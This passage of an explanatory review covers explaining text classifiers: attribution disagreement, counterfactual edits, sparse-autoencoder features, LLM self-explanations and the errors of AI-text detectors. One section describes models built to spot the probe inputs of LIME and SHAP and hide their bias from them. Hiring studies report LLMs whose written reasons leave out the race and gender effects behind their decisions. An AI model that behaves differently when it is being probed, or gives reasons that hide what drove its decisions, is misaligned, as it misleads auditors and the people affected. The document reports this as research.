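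Their mathematics assumes continuous inputs, but a similar choice can arise with job applications. If a rejected applicant could succeed by adding either a licence or two years of experience, slightly rewording the application might change which one an explanation recommends. An explanation that listed both would avoid this. Because either change would be enough, two explanations that recommend different changes can both be correct.

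### A broader claim that needs caution

*The Attribution Impossibility* argues that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features without ties, not that the attributions add up to the output. The core argument is that if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, any fixed ranking of the two must be wrong for some of the models. The preprint recommends averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties where the order is unclear.

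The core argument is sound, but the preprint offers little evidence about text classifiers. Most of its evidence comes from tree-based models on tabular data. Its one experiment with a language model measures attention weights, and the preprint presents the result as preliminary evidence, not an extension of the theorem. Adding random noise to the weights made 88% of neighbouring token pairs unstable, far more than actual fine-tuning did, so this figure is a poor guide to ordinary retraining.

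The preprint also wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which is why the theorem applies to them. A computer has checked the preprint's own theorems, but this only confirms that they follow from their assumptions. It doesn't verify the preprint's description of other work or show that the assumptions hold for a particular classifier.

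### Explanations that someone has made misleading

A model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations misleading. Slack et al. (2020), cited by both Krishna et al. and Fokkema et al., showed that a model can hide its bias from LIME and SHAP. If the model can detect the artificial inputs these methods rely on, it can apply a harmless rule to them and a biased one to real cases.

Whoever writes the text can also influence the explanation. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) showed that small changes in wording can alter the explanation without changing the prediction.

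An owner who wants a reassuring explanation may be able to get one without tampering with anything. Five methods with ten seeds each produce fifty maps, and the owner can publish the most reassuring one. In the census example, choosing XGBoost instead of logistic regression would keep sex out of the top three features. An outsider can't detect this selection from the published map. Recording the method, settings and seed before computing any explanations leaves less room for such selection, and an auditor who can query the model on realistic texts can check the result independently.

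### What to do when two maps disagree

Before comparing two attribution maps, the analyst should check that both explain the same output in the same units, and note any difference in their baselines or in how they remove words.

The next step is to run each sampling-based method at least five times with different seeds. If two runs of LIME differ from each other as much as LIME differs from integrated gradients, LIME needs more samples before the two methods can be meaningfully compared.

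If the maps still highlight different passages, the analyst can test each one by removing it and rerunning the classifier. For the rejected reference, the analyst would remove only "often late", then only "adequate", then both. The table shows how to read the most common results.

| Without "often late" | Without "adequate" | Without both | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepted | rejected | accepted | "often late" was decisive |
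| rejected | rejected | accepted | either phrase was enough for rejection |
| accepted | accepted | accepted | rejection required both phrases |
| rejected | rejected | rejected | the rest of the text was enough for rejection |

If the classifier accepts the reference when "often late" is removed but rejects it when both phrases are removed, the effect of one phrase depends on the other. The analyst should record the scores as well as the decisions, since a reference can still be rejected, but by a much smaller margin. Repeating the test with natural replacements for the phrases is also worthwhile.

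Accepting the explanation that most methods support is a poor substitute for these tests. Related methods often agree because they share part of their calculation, so three gradient methods could form a majority against LIME without providing three independent pieces of evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, which would let the developer control how much they disagree. That could confuse users less, but agreement produced by training is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful.

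If the tests show that either phrase was enough, the applicant should hear about both.

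## Explanations that do not rest on highlighted words

Someone affected by a classifier's decision may want to know what would have changed it, where the model learned a pattern, or whether their gender affected the result. Scores for individual words don't directly answer these questions. Other methods rewrite the text, search the training data, examine the network's internal vectors, or prompt the model to explain its decision. A developer can also choose a classifier whose calculations people can follow.

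### Changing the text until the decision changes

A counterfactual edit is a small, natural change to a text that changes the classifier's decision. A counterfactual generator has to find both the passage to change and its replacement, whereas an analyst comparing two heat maps removes phrases that the maps have already highlighted.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use a second language model, the editor. They train it on texts in which they have masked 20% to 55% of the tokens, choosing those with the largest gradients. The editor sees the label and the masked text, and learns to restore the missing words. To explain a decision, they give it the text with a different label, normally the classifier's second choice, and search for an edit:

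1. Mask a share of the text, again starting with the largest gradients.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps in 15 ways, and run the classifier on each version.
3. Use binary search to find the smallest share that changes the decision.
4. If no version changes it, keep the three most promising ones and start again, for up to three rounds.

With a RoBERTa classifier, this reversed the decision for all 5,000 film reviews in the test and changed 17.3% of the words on average. That is about 40 words in a 230-word review, which is more than most readers would call a small change. For newsgroup messages in six topics, it succeeded 99.2% of the time and changed 26.1% of the words. The edited texts were about as fluent as the originals. Masking random tokens instead still reversed every film review decision but changed 25.7% of the words. Someone who can see the classifier's scores but not its weights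 could therefore use a similar search, with larger edits.

The edit needed to change a decision also depends on which alternative decision is chosen. In an example from Ross and colleagues, the answer to "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" is "the drawer". Deleting "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", while replacing "clean" with "dirty" changes it to "in the laundry hamper".

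Even for a single alternative class, several edits may each be enough to change the prediction. Suppose a job reference has log-odds of −1 and needs 0 to pass. Deleting "often late" adds 1.8, replacing "adequate" with "excellent" adds 1.3, and mentioning a licence adds 1.5, so any of the three is enough. A search that stops at its first success returns only one of them, and because the editor samples its replacements at random, a second run may return another. It is better to collect several edits and discard those that would make the text untrue.

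The main weakness is that a successful edit can contain changes that made no difference. The analyst can undo the changes one at a time to see which are needed to reverse the decision. An edit can also introduce evidence unrelated to the original text. Adding "3 out of 10" to a favourable review may reverse the decision, but it doesn't explain why the classifier labelled the original review positive. The usual quality measures don't detect either problem. *iFlip* (2026), for example, measures how often the decision changes, how similar the two texts are and how fluent the new one is.

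### Finding the training examples behind a decision

A developer who finds that a classifier treats "Flemish" as a sign of opinion may want to know which training articles caused this. The influence of a training example is the difference between the classifier's score and the score it would have given if trained without that example.

Suppose a very simple classifier's training data includes five articles containing "Flemish", four opinion pieces and one news article, so it gives such articles a 0.8 probability of being opinion. Removing one opinion piece would lower that probability to 0.75, so that piece has an influence of 0.05. Removing the news article would raise it to 1, so the news article has an influence of −0.2, four times the magnitude.

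For a fine-tuned classifier, the direct method is to retrain without each example in turn. In the French news study, with 8,000 articles and eight minutes per model, this would take 44 days on one graphics card, and differences between seeds could easily hide the effect of a single article. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

influence of z on x ≈ −(1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

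Here f(x) is the score to explain, L(z) is the training error on example z, and n is the number of training examples. Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the average training error. An example has a large influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that strongly affects the score. For BERT's 110 million weights, H would have about 12 quadrillion entries, so software has to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which a few passes through the data don't guarantee.

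Searching for similar training texts takes much less computation than estimating influence, but even a near-copy of a rejected application may have made no difference if the model learned the same thing from hundreds of other examples. Once an attribution has pointed to a suspicious word, a plain search for that word can be more useful. Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed the shortcut in the newsgroup messages this way, without estimating the influence of any single message.

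Training examples are mainly useful to developers, who can correct or remove them. An applicant shown them would often see other people's applications, which the organisation may have no right to disclose.

### Features inside the network

A biography can indicate a person's gender through pronouns, a first name, a women's college and many other details. A heat map scores this evidence word by word, but the network may represent gender as a single direction in its activations, which researchers can find and remove.

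A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits an internal vector x into a sum of such directions, called features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present, b is a constant vector and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large values of fᵢ, so most features are zero for any given text. If a nursing feature has a value of 2 and a female-pronoun feature has a value of 3, a researcher can set the pronoun feature to 0, leave the nursing feature unchanged and run the rest of the network.

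Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this method to repair a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses to make gender predict the label perfectly. Using a version of integrated gradients, they estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's performance and selected the 67 with the largest effects. For each one, they read the texts in which it was strongest and checked which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, many of them related to gender, and set those 55 to zero.

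The table shows results on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should match the gender labels about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
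| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining on the same biased biographies, the repaired classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data. The researchers could not use individual neurons in place of features, because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the biographies experiment with a method that needs fewer features and much less computing time, particularly for large models.

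The experiment is a strong demonstration, but on an easy case. Pythia-70M is smaller than BERT, the task had only two professions, and the researchers who judged the features had planted the gender cue themselves. A reviewer who didn't know what to look for might have kept some of the 55 features. The autoencoders also failed to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variation in the vectors, which stays unexplained. Training autoencoders for a new model takes a lot of computing, but it only has to be done once.

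### Reasons that the model writes

A fine-tuned encoder with a classification head can't write a reason for its label, but a generative model used as a classifier can give one along with the label. The reason takes almost no extra effort to produce and is easy to read, but it is more output from the same model, so it needs testing like any other explanation.

The basic test is to add something to the input that might change the model's decision, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a sentence about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting "secretly" changes the model's judgement of Jordan, a faithful explanation of the new judgement should mention the secrecy.

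Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran a test of this kind on hiring. They took real IT résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked several models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With simple prompts, interview rates hardly differed between groups. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

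None of the written reasons mentioned race or gender; they cited only ordinary professional considerations. Karvonen and Marks checked them with a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. They also found no mention of race or gender in Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning on 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision. The instructions against bias may have discouraged the models from mentioning race, so other prompts might produce some mentions. The prompts also mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions used in real screening.

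The researchers then looked for the cause inside four open models. At each layer, they calculated the average vector for each group, took the difference as a direction, and moved every vector to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The differences in interview rates fell below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 in all of them. The change also reduced bias when a college affiliation was the only hint of race. These results are much better evidence that demographic information affected the decisions than anything the models wrote.

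Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this choice. One language model reads a sample of applications and suggests factors that might matter. The program then creates versions of each application with and without the factor and compares the tested model's decisions. It reports a factor if the effect is statistically significant and the tested model cites the factor in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

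The researchers applied this to seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. For hiring, they used the résumés from the earlier study and found unmentioned effects of gender in five models, all favouring women, with effects of about 3 to 5 points overall. The search also found factors that nobody had specified. Gemma 3 27B, for example, approved formally worded loan applications 4.4 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often and cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

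About a third of the reported effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, so they are best treated as hypotheses to test. The rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended factor. A high rate of mentions doesn't make an explanation faithful, because the count includes reasons that dismiss a factor. In loan decisions, for example, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant.

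### What written reasons are still good for

Written reasons can omit an important cause and still help people predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two characteristics. Five other models saw the decision on the first case and predicted the decision on the second, once with the written explanation and once without. The measure is

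gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they prevent a third of the errors, so the gain is 0.33. The actual gains were between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger. An organisation that has a chatbot write reasons for an encoder's decisions therefore can't count on similar results.

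But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

In the income task, features such as education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while sex and race did not. This is consistent with the hiring results, because Mayne and colleagues measured whether an explanation helps to predict decisions overall. An explanation can still do well on that measure if it leaves out a cause responsible for a few percent of decisions, but an audit of discrimination needs to detect such causes.

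A model's stated reason can be tested more precisely when it is more specific. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked models to choose between encyclopedia entries and name a fact that a rejected entry lacked, then added a sentence stating that fact and asked again. With three models and four options, this moved the choice to the rejected entry more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57), but the result did not hold with three other models or with six options. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the entry already contained the fact. A rejection letter based on such a reason might tell an applicant to supply a certificate that was already in the application.

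A model can also propose its own counterfactual edit, which the user can check by running the model once more on the edited text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested ten models on film reviews and on inference between sentences. Each doubling of model size raised the share of edits that reversed the model's own decision by about 12 percentage points. Asking the model to name its reasons before editing made the explanations more plausible, since the edits were smaller and agreed better with what people had marked as important, but less faithful, since fewer edits reversed the model's decision.

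*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that models can report their own reasoning at all, because they have no access to the process that produces their output. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for a model's own explanations, which suggests this is too strong. There is clearer support for the paper's other objection, that asking for an explanation may change the decision. In the hiring study, having the models reason before they answered removed the bias in one setting, though the bias returned when the prompt asked for the top 10%. An explanation requested afterwards may therefore describe a decision that the model would have made differently if it had explained itself first.

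### Classifiers built to be interpretable

In logistic regression on word counts, the calculation itself explains the decision. A concept bottleneck extends this idea to neural networks. One part of the model scores the text on a list of concepts named by people, and a second part, usually linear, computes the decision from those scores alone.

Suppose a model scores a job reference 0.2 for punctuality, 0.9 for skill and 0.7 for teamwork, and computes z = 2 × punctuality + skill + teamwork − 2.5. Here z is −0.5, so the model rejects the candidate. If a reviewer reads the reference and corrects the punctuality score to 0.8, z rises to 0.7 and the candidate passes. A reviewer can't correct a decision in a comparable way with a heat map.

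The weakness is the first part, which is still an ordinary neural network. Nobody can see why it gave punctuality a score of 0.2, and the score may reflect more than punctuality. In the biographies experiment, the concept bottleneck reduced the match with gender from 87.4% to 60.1%, but not to 50%. Someone also has to choose the concepts and label examples of them, and a short list may miss evidence the task needs.

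Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, try to remove the limit on the number of concepts. Their company, Guide Labs, used software to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts and trained a generative model, Steerling-8B, on that text. Before the final layer, the model splits its internal vector into known concepts and a remainder, so each logit is an exact sum of their contributions. The model was also trained on masked text, so masking a word to measure its effect doesn't produce an unfamiliar input. Its output can be traced to words and training data as well as concepts.

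In the company's own tests, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. In smaller experiments, the performance lost by adding concepts did not grow with the size of the model. The comparison with other models doesn't separate this loss from the effect of less training, and general benchmarks don't show how accurately the model would classify job references. An exact sum also doesn't guarantee that a concept's name describes what it measures, and the remainder has no name.

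### Explain the opaque model or replace it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An explanation that always agreed with the opaque model could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, especially for data whose features already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous convictions. She thinks that when many different models fit the data equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

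The usual reply is that text is not that kind of data, because a word such as "missed" can count for or against an applicant depending on the words around it. A model that adds up single words can't represent this, so it can make considerably more errors, and a clear explanation does little for applicants who are wrongly rejected. In the French news study, logistic regression made more errors than any of the fine-tuned models, and the gap was wider on articles from another newspaper.

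This reply is convincing only if the opaque model's extra accuracy is genuine. In the biographies experiment, a classifier that relied on gender would have scored very well on any test set that resembled the training data. On the balanced set, the original classifier got only 24.4% right in its worst group. Testing on the developer's own data can therefore exaggerate how much accuracy an organisation would lose by switching to a model that can't use the shortcut.

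Rudin's argument is strongest for short forms and structured records, and weaker for long free text, where no interpretable classifier has an established record of matching fine-tuned encoders. Even there, an organisation can measure the loss of accuracy instead of assuming it, by training both kinds of model and comparing them on texts from actual use, with separate results for each group of people. On 1,000 texts, accuracies of 95% and 94% do not differ significantly by the test that Bogaert and colleagues used for equivalent models, so a gap of that size is no reason to prefer the opaque model. If the gap is larger, the organisation can estimate how many more people the interpretable model would misclassify, and how many of those errors a reviewer would catch by following the model's calculation.

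## What an attribution cannot settle about a person

Suppose a university runs a student's essay through a detector of machine-written text, which flags the essay and highlights "plays a crucial role" and several similar phrases. The student may want to know which words raised the score, whether such phrases are a fair reason to suspect anyone, whether the accusation is true, and what would get it withdrawn. An attribution addresses only the first question. Even a perfectly faithful attribution can accompany a false accusation, because people also use the highlighted phrases.

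| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Which words raised the score? | an attribution that has passed tests on this detector |
| Are they a legitimate reason for suspicion? | how often people write them, and which people |
| Is the accusation true? | drafts, version history, a conversation about the essay |
| What would change the decision? | new scores for edited versions, and the university's rules on appeals |

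### How a detector learns to recognise machine-written text

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. The perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of 0.25, and 20 if every token has a probability of 0.05. Generated text tends to have low perplexity.

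A fine-tuned detector learns from labelled examples. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, built one for Czech. They took newspaper, magazine and book texts from 2009 to 2019, gave GPT-4o a short sample of each, and had it write a matching text. They put a classification head on RobeCzech, a Czech model similar to RoBERTa, and trained it on 4,766 human and generated texts. On unseen texts from the same sources, the detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of human texts as generated. But it wrongly flagged 15% of Wikipedia articles, 28% of online news articles and 66% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. It had learned to tell GPT-4o's texts from the kinds of human writing it was trained on, and it often misclassified other kinds.

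Commercial detectors use broader training data. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), GPTZero trains a neural classifier on human texts and on output from several language models, and Pangram trains on human texts paired with closely matching generated ones. The two still disagreed in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), where GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. A heat map from either detector would not show which was right.

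Plagiarism software can show the source that a student copied. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors can't provide such evidence, so nobody can check their output against a source. The phrases that an attribution method highlights have no original to be compared with, although they may look like matched passages in a plagiarism report.

### Errors on second-language writers

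The best-known evidence of unequal errors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. According to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), all seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them. The 18 essays had lower perplexity than the others, which suggests that a limited vocabulary made them more predictable.

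When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them. A student who wrote an essay without AI could therefore have avoided a false accusation by having ChatGPT revise it. The edit shows what would change the score, but it is not evidence of who wrote the original essay.

The study was small, and the two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as language. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) objects to the size of the dataset and cites evidence that carefully developed detectors are not necessarily biased. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, replied that it had found a significant difference only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

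Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the 2023 essays. It wrongly flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, so the gap was smaller but still large. They found no systematic gap in Czech. Learners of Czech make more grammatical mistakes than native speakers. These mistakes make their texts less predictable, which outweighs the effect of a smaller vocabulary.

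Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, and was 93% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa detector from 2019. Such extreme rates may come from badly placed thresholds, and the study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. It does show the effect of style, because the researchers also scored each manuscript after a native speaker had edited it. Editing lowered the error rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Advice to write more like a native speaker would therefore help with one detector and hurt with the other. (One of the researchers works for the editing company, which supplied the data.)

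Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) report the most favourable results in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran GPTZero on essays from applicants to an American master's programme. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence, its strictest setting flagged only 0.1% to 0.3% of essays. They found no evidence of a higher error rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test, but the low flag rates imply only a few dozen wrongly flagged applicants, too few to rule out a moderate gap. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software.

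| Human-written texts | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL essays (Liang and colleagues) | average of seven | 61% |
| The same TOEFL essays (Al Ali and colleagues) | Plagramme | 23% |
| Non-native academic manuscripts (Park and colleagues) | RoBERTa, 2019 | 93% |
| The same manuscripts (Park and colleagues) | Binoculars | 0% |
| Admissions essays (Isley and colleagues) | GPTZero, strictest setting | 0.1–0.3% |

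With differences this large, a general claim that detectors are or aren't biased is little help in judging a particular accusation. A university needs to know its detector's error rates, at the threshold it uses, on work by students like its own.

### How many flagged essays are human work

Even a detector with a low error rate can produce many false accusations when most essays are genuine. Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, of which 500 are machine-written. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,500. It flags 450 machine-written essays and 190 human ones, so about 30% of the 640 flagged essays are human work.

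The general formula for the share of flags that are wrong is

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]

where b is the share of essays that are machine-written, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of human essays that it wrongly flags. If half the essays were machine-written, only 100 of 4,600 flags would be wrong, or about 2%. With the original 500 machine-written essays and an f of 0.1%, the result would also be about 2%.

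The detector highlights words in all 640 essays. An attribution method divides the score among the words whether or not the label is correct, and the 190 human essays crossed the threshold because they contained the same kinds of cues as the other 450. Neither the presence of highlighted words nor their plausibility helps to tell the two groups apart.

The real share of flags that are wrong may be much lower. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 29.4% of the admissions essays in the study by Isley and colleagues. If it still wrongly flagged 0.3% of human essays, at most about 1% of those flags were wrong. But this share depends on the detector's setting. In the 2020 cycle, the strictest setting flagged 0.7% of applicants for at least one essay, while counting "mixed" results and all confidence levels raised that to 6.4%.

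Applicants submitted five essays each. If the detector has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each essay, and its errors are independent, the chance that an applicant gets at least one false flag is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A student who submits dozens of essays over a degree faces a higher risk.

Small tests can't establish that a detector is safe to use on thousands of essays. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean around 140 false accusations among 9,500 human essays. Sellers claim far lower rates. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports 0.08% from GPTZero's own benchmark, which would mean about eight false accusations.

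### Accusations in 2025 and 2026

Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero for an essay on Christian and Islamic civilisations. According to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish account of reporting by The Times, his professor told him that Turnitin had put the probability of AI use at 100%. Newby says he repeatedly asked to see the evidence and the university refused. He sued in October 2025, and a judge ruled in his favour the following January, after his family had spent over $100,000 on the case. Even with a heat map to examine, he would still have needed evidence of how he worked to show that he wrote the essay.

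Some accusations of AI use don't depend on a detector's score. A University of Michigan student with an anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder sued after an instructor accused her three times of using AI. CBS News' *University of Michigan student accused of using AI suing school* reports that, according to her complaint, the instructor relied on his impression of her style and on AI texts generated from her own outlines. Such texts would probably resemble her essays whether or not she had used AI. The complaint also says that her conditions can lead to a formal tone and meticulous structure. An attribution that traced a high detector score to these traits would not settle the central dispute, because both sides could accept it and still disagree about where the traits came from. The lawsuit was continuing in July 2026, when Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline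 for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reported that she could not sue under a pseudonym.

A student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for allegedly AI-generated work (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*).

### Group membership spread over many words

A proxy is a feature that stands in for another, such as a dialect word that signals ethnic group. Readers can easily spot one strong proxy on a heat map but may miss many weak ones.

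Suppose a toxicity classifier starts at log-odds of −3 and deletes any comment that scores above 0. An insult adds 0.8, and each dialect spelling or grammatical form adds 0.1. A comment with the insult and 25 dialect forms scores −3 + 0.8 + 2.5 = 0.3, so the classifier deletes it. The same comment in standard English scores −2.2 and is not deleted.

The heat map colours the insult eight times as strongly as any dialect form, so a moderator will conclude that the insult was the reason for the decision. Removing the insult will seem to confirm this, because the comment then scores −0.5 and stays up. Both results are correct, but a person who uses the same insult in standard English keeps their comment. The attributions of the dialect forms total 2.5, but someone would add them up only if they already suspected that those words belonged together.

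Names, colleges and clubs can work the same way in job applications. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, a college affiliation alone signaled race, so removing names doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores race.

Toxicity classifiers and AI detectors can disadvantage people because of how they write. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) cites research on LGBTQ discussion spaces, where words that would be offensive elsewhere can be part of how members normally talk. A toxicity classifier that flags these words restricts the people it is supposed to protect. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in AI detectors, found performance gaps that disadvantage dialectal and informal English, even though some of the detectors had high overall accuracy.

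An AI detector may respond to a property of the whole text. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that fine-tuned detectors largely measure how typical a text is, much as perplexity does, and that this explains their errors on second-language writers. Al Ali and colleagues found only weak correlations (0.2 or less) between a text's predictability and their detectors' scores, so the explanation may not hold for every detector or language. Where it does hold, an attribution would give nearly every word a little credit, and the few words shaded darkest would not reveal the cause.

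### Comparing groups instead of explaining single decisions

A group-level audit measures how often a classifier makes mistakes on each group of people. For an AI detector, the audit must use the same threshold the university uses and texts that were certainly written by humans, such as essays from before ChatGPT.

Suppose second-language students wrote 1,000 of the 9,500 human essays in the example. If the detector wrongly flags 110 of these and 80 of the other 8,500, its overall error rate is still 2%. But the rate is 11% for second-language students and 0.9% for everyone else. Nobody could discover this from the 190 heat maps alone, because they contain no information about the essays that passed.

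Audits need many texts because errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%, an auditor needs about 1,100 human texts from each group. Plagramme made no mistakes on the 29 essays by proficient learners of Czech, but its true error rate on such essays could still be almost 10%.

A gap between groups can also have a cause unrelated to the writers. The RobeCzech detector at first wrongly flagged 48% of essays by learners of Czech and 28% of those by native schoolchildren, which looked like clear bias. Al Ali and colleagues then noticed that the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces. When they replaced these characters, the schoolchildren's error rate rose to 58%, higher than the learners'. The detector had apparently associated rare characters with human authorship. A heat map would have helped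 little, because readers can't see the difference between the two kinds of space.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) objects more broadly that audits compare writers by language or dialect and overlook the conditions in which they wrote. The same person may get different scores for a timed exam and an essay written at home. Comparing two versions of the same text, as in the study of edited manuscripts, avoids much of this problem. For a toxicity classifier, an auditor can ask people who speak the dialect to rewrite comments in standard English without changing the meaning, then count how often the decision changes. In the example with the insult, this would immediately show the dialect's effect.

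### When the random seed decides

Equivalent models can produce different decisions for the same text, as well as different explanations for the same decision. A platform that trains its toxicity classifier with another random seed may keep a post it would otherwise have deleted. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Gomez and colleagues fine-tuned a RoBERTa-based toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 models whose error rates were close to that of a published model. At least two of the 35 disagreed on 34.2% of the texts from four datasets. In a second experiment with 16 models and different training data, the figure was 23.9%.

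A text counts toward these figures even if 34 models agree and one doesn't, so the share tends to grow as researchers add models. Two randomly chosen models disagreed on only 8.3% of texts in the first experiment and 6.9% in the second, so the figures don't mean that retraining would change a third of all decisions. All the disagreement in the first experiment falls on 34.2% of the texts, and two models disagree on about 24% of those. This corresponds to a typical split of about five models against thirty.

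Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge flipping a coin. If thirty of thirty-five models would accept a post, the coin is heavily weighted toward acceptance, but the person still loses the post if the platform happens to use one of the other five.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult texts. On three of the four datasets, the published model was right only 58% to 68% of the time, so conflicts would probably be rarer on ordinary posts. But difficulty doesn't explain all the conflicts. The models disagreed most on statements that had divided human annotators, but they sometimes disagreed on statements that all the annotators had labelled the same way.

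The conflicts were also more common for some groups than for others. In the first experiment, the models gave conflicting decisions on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements and 30% of statements attacking women or men, and the differences between groups were larger in the second. The figures group statements by whom they target, so they concern how consistently a classifier protects people from abuse and don't show whose posts it deletes.

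An attribution describes only the model that made the decision, so it can't show whether a model trained with a different seed would have decided differently. To check, a developer can train ten models with different seeds and send the texts on which they disagree to a human reviewer. A majority vote among the models makes decisions more consistent, but the majority can still be wrong.

Advice about how to get a better decision is also less reliable when models vary. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, cite several studies in which changes that reversed one model's decision often failed with an equally good model. A rejected applicant who follows such advice may fail again because the employer has since retrained its classifier.

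Ganesh and colleagues add that variation between models isn't always harmful. If every employer used the same classifier, it would reject the same applicants everywhere, and deliberate randomness could give them a chance somewhere. This argument is reasonable for scarce opportunities such as jobs, but it doesn't apply to an accusation of cheating, which is either true or false.

### Bad cues that attributions have exposed

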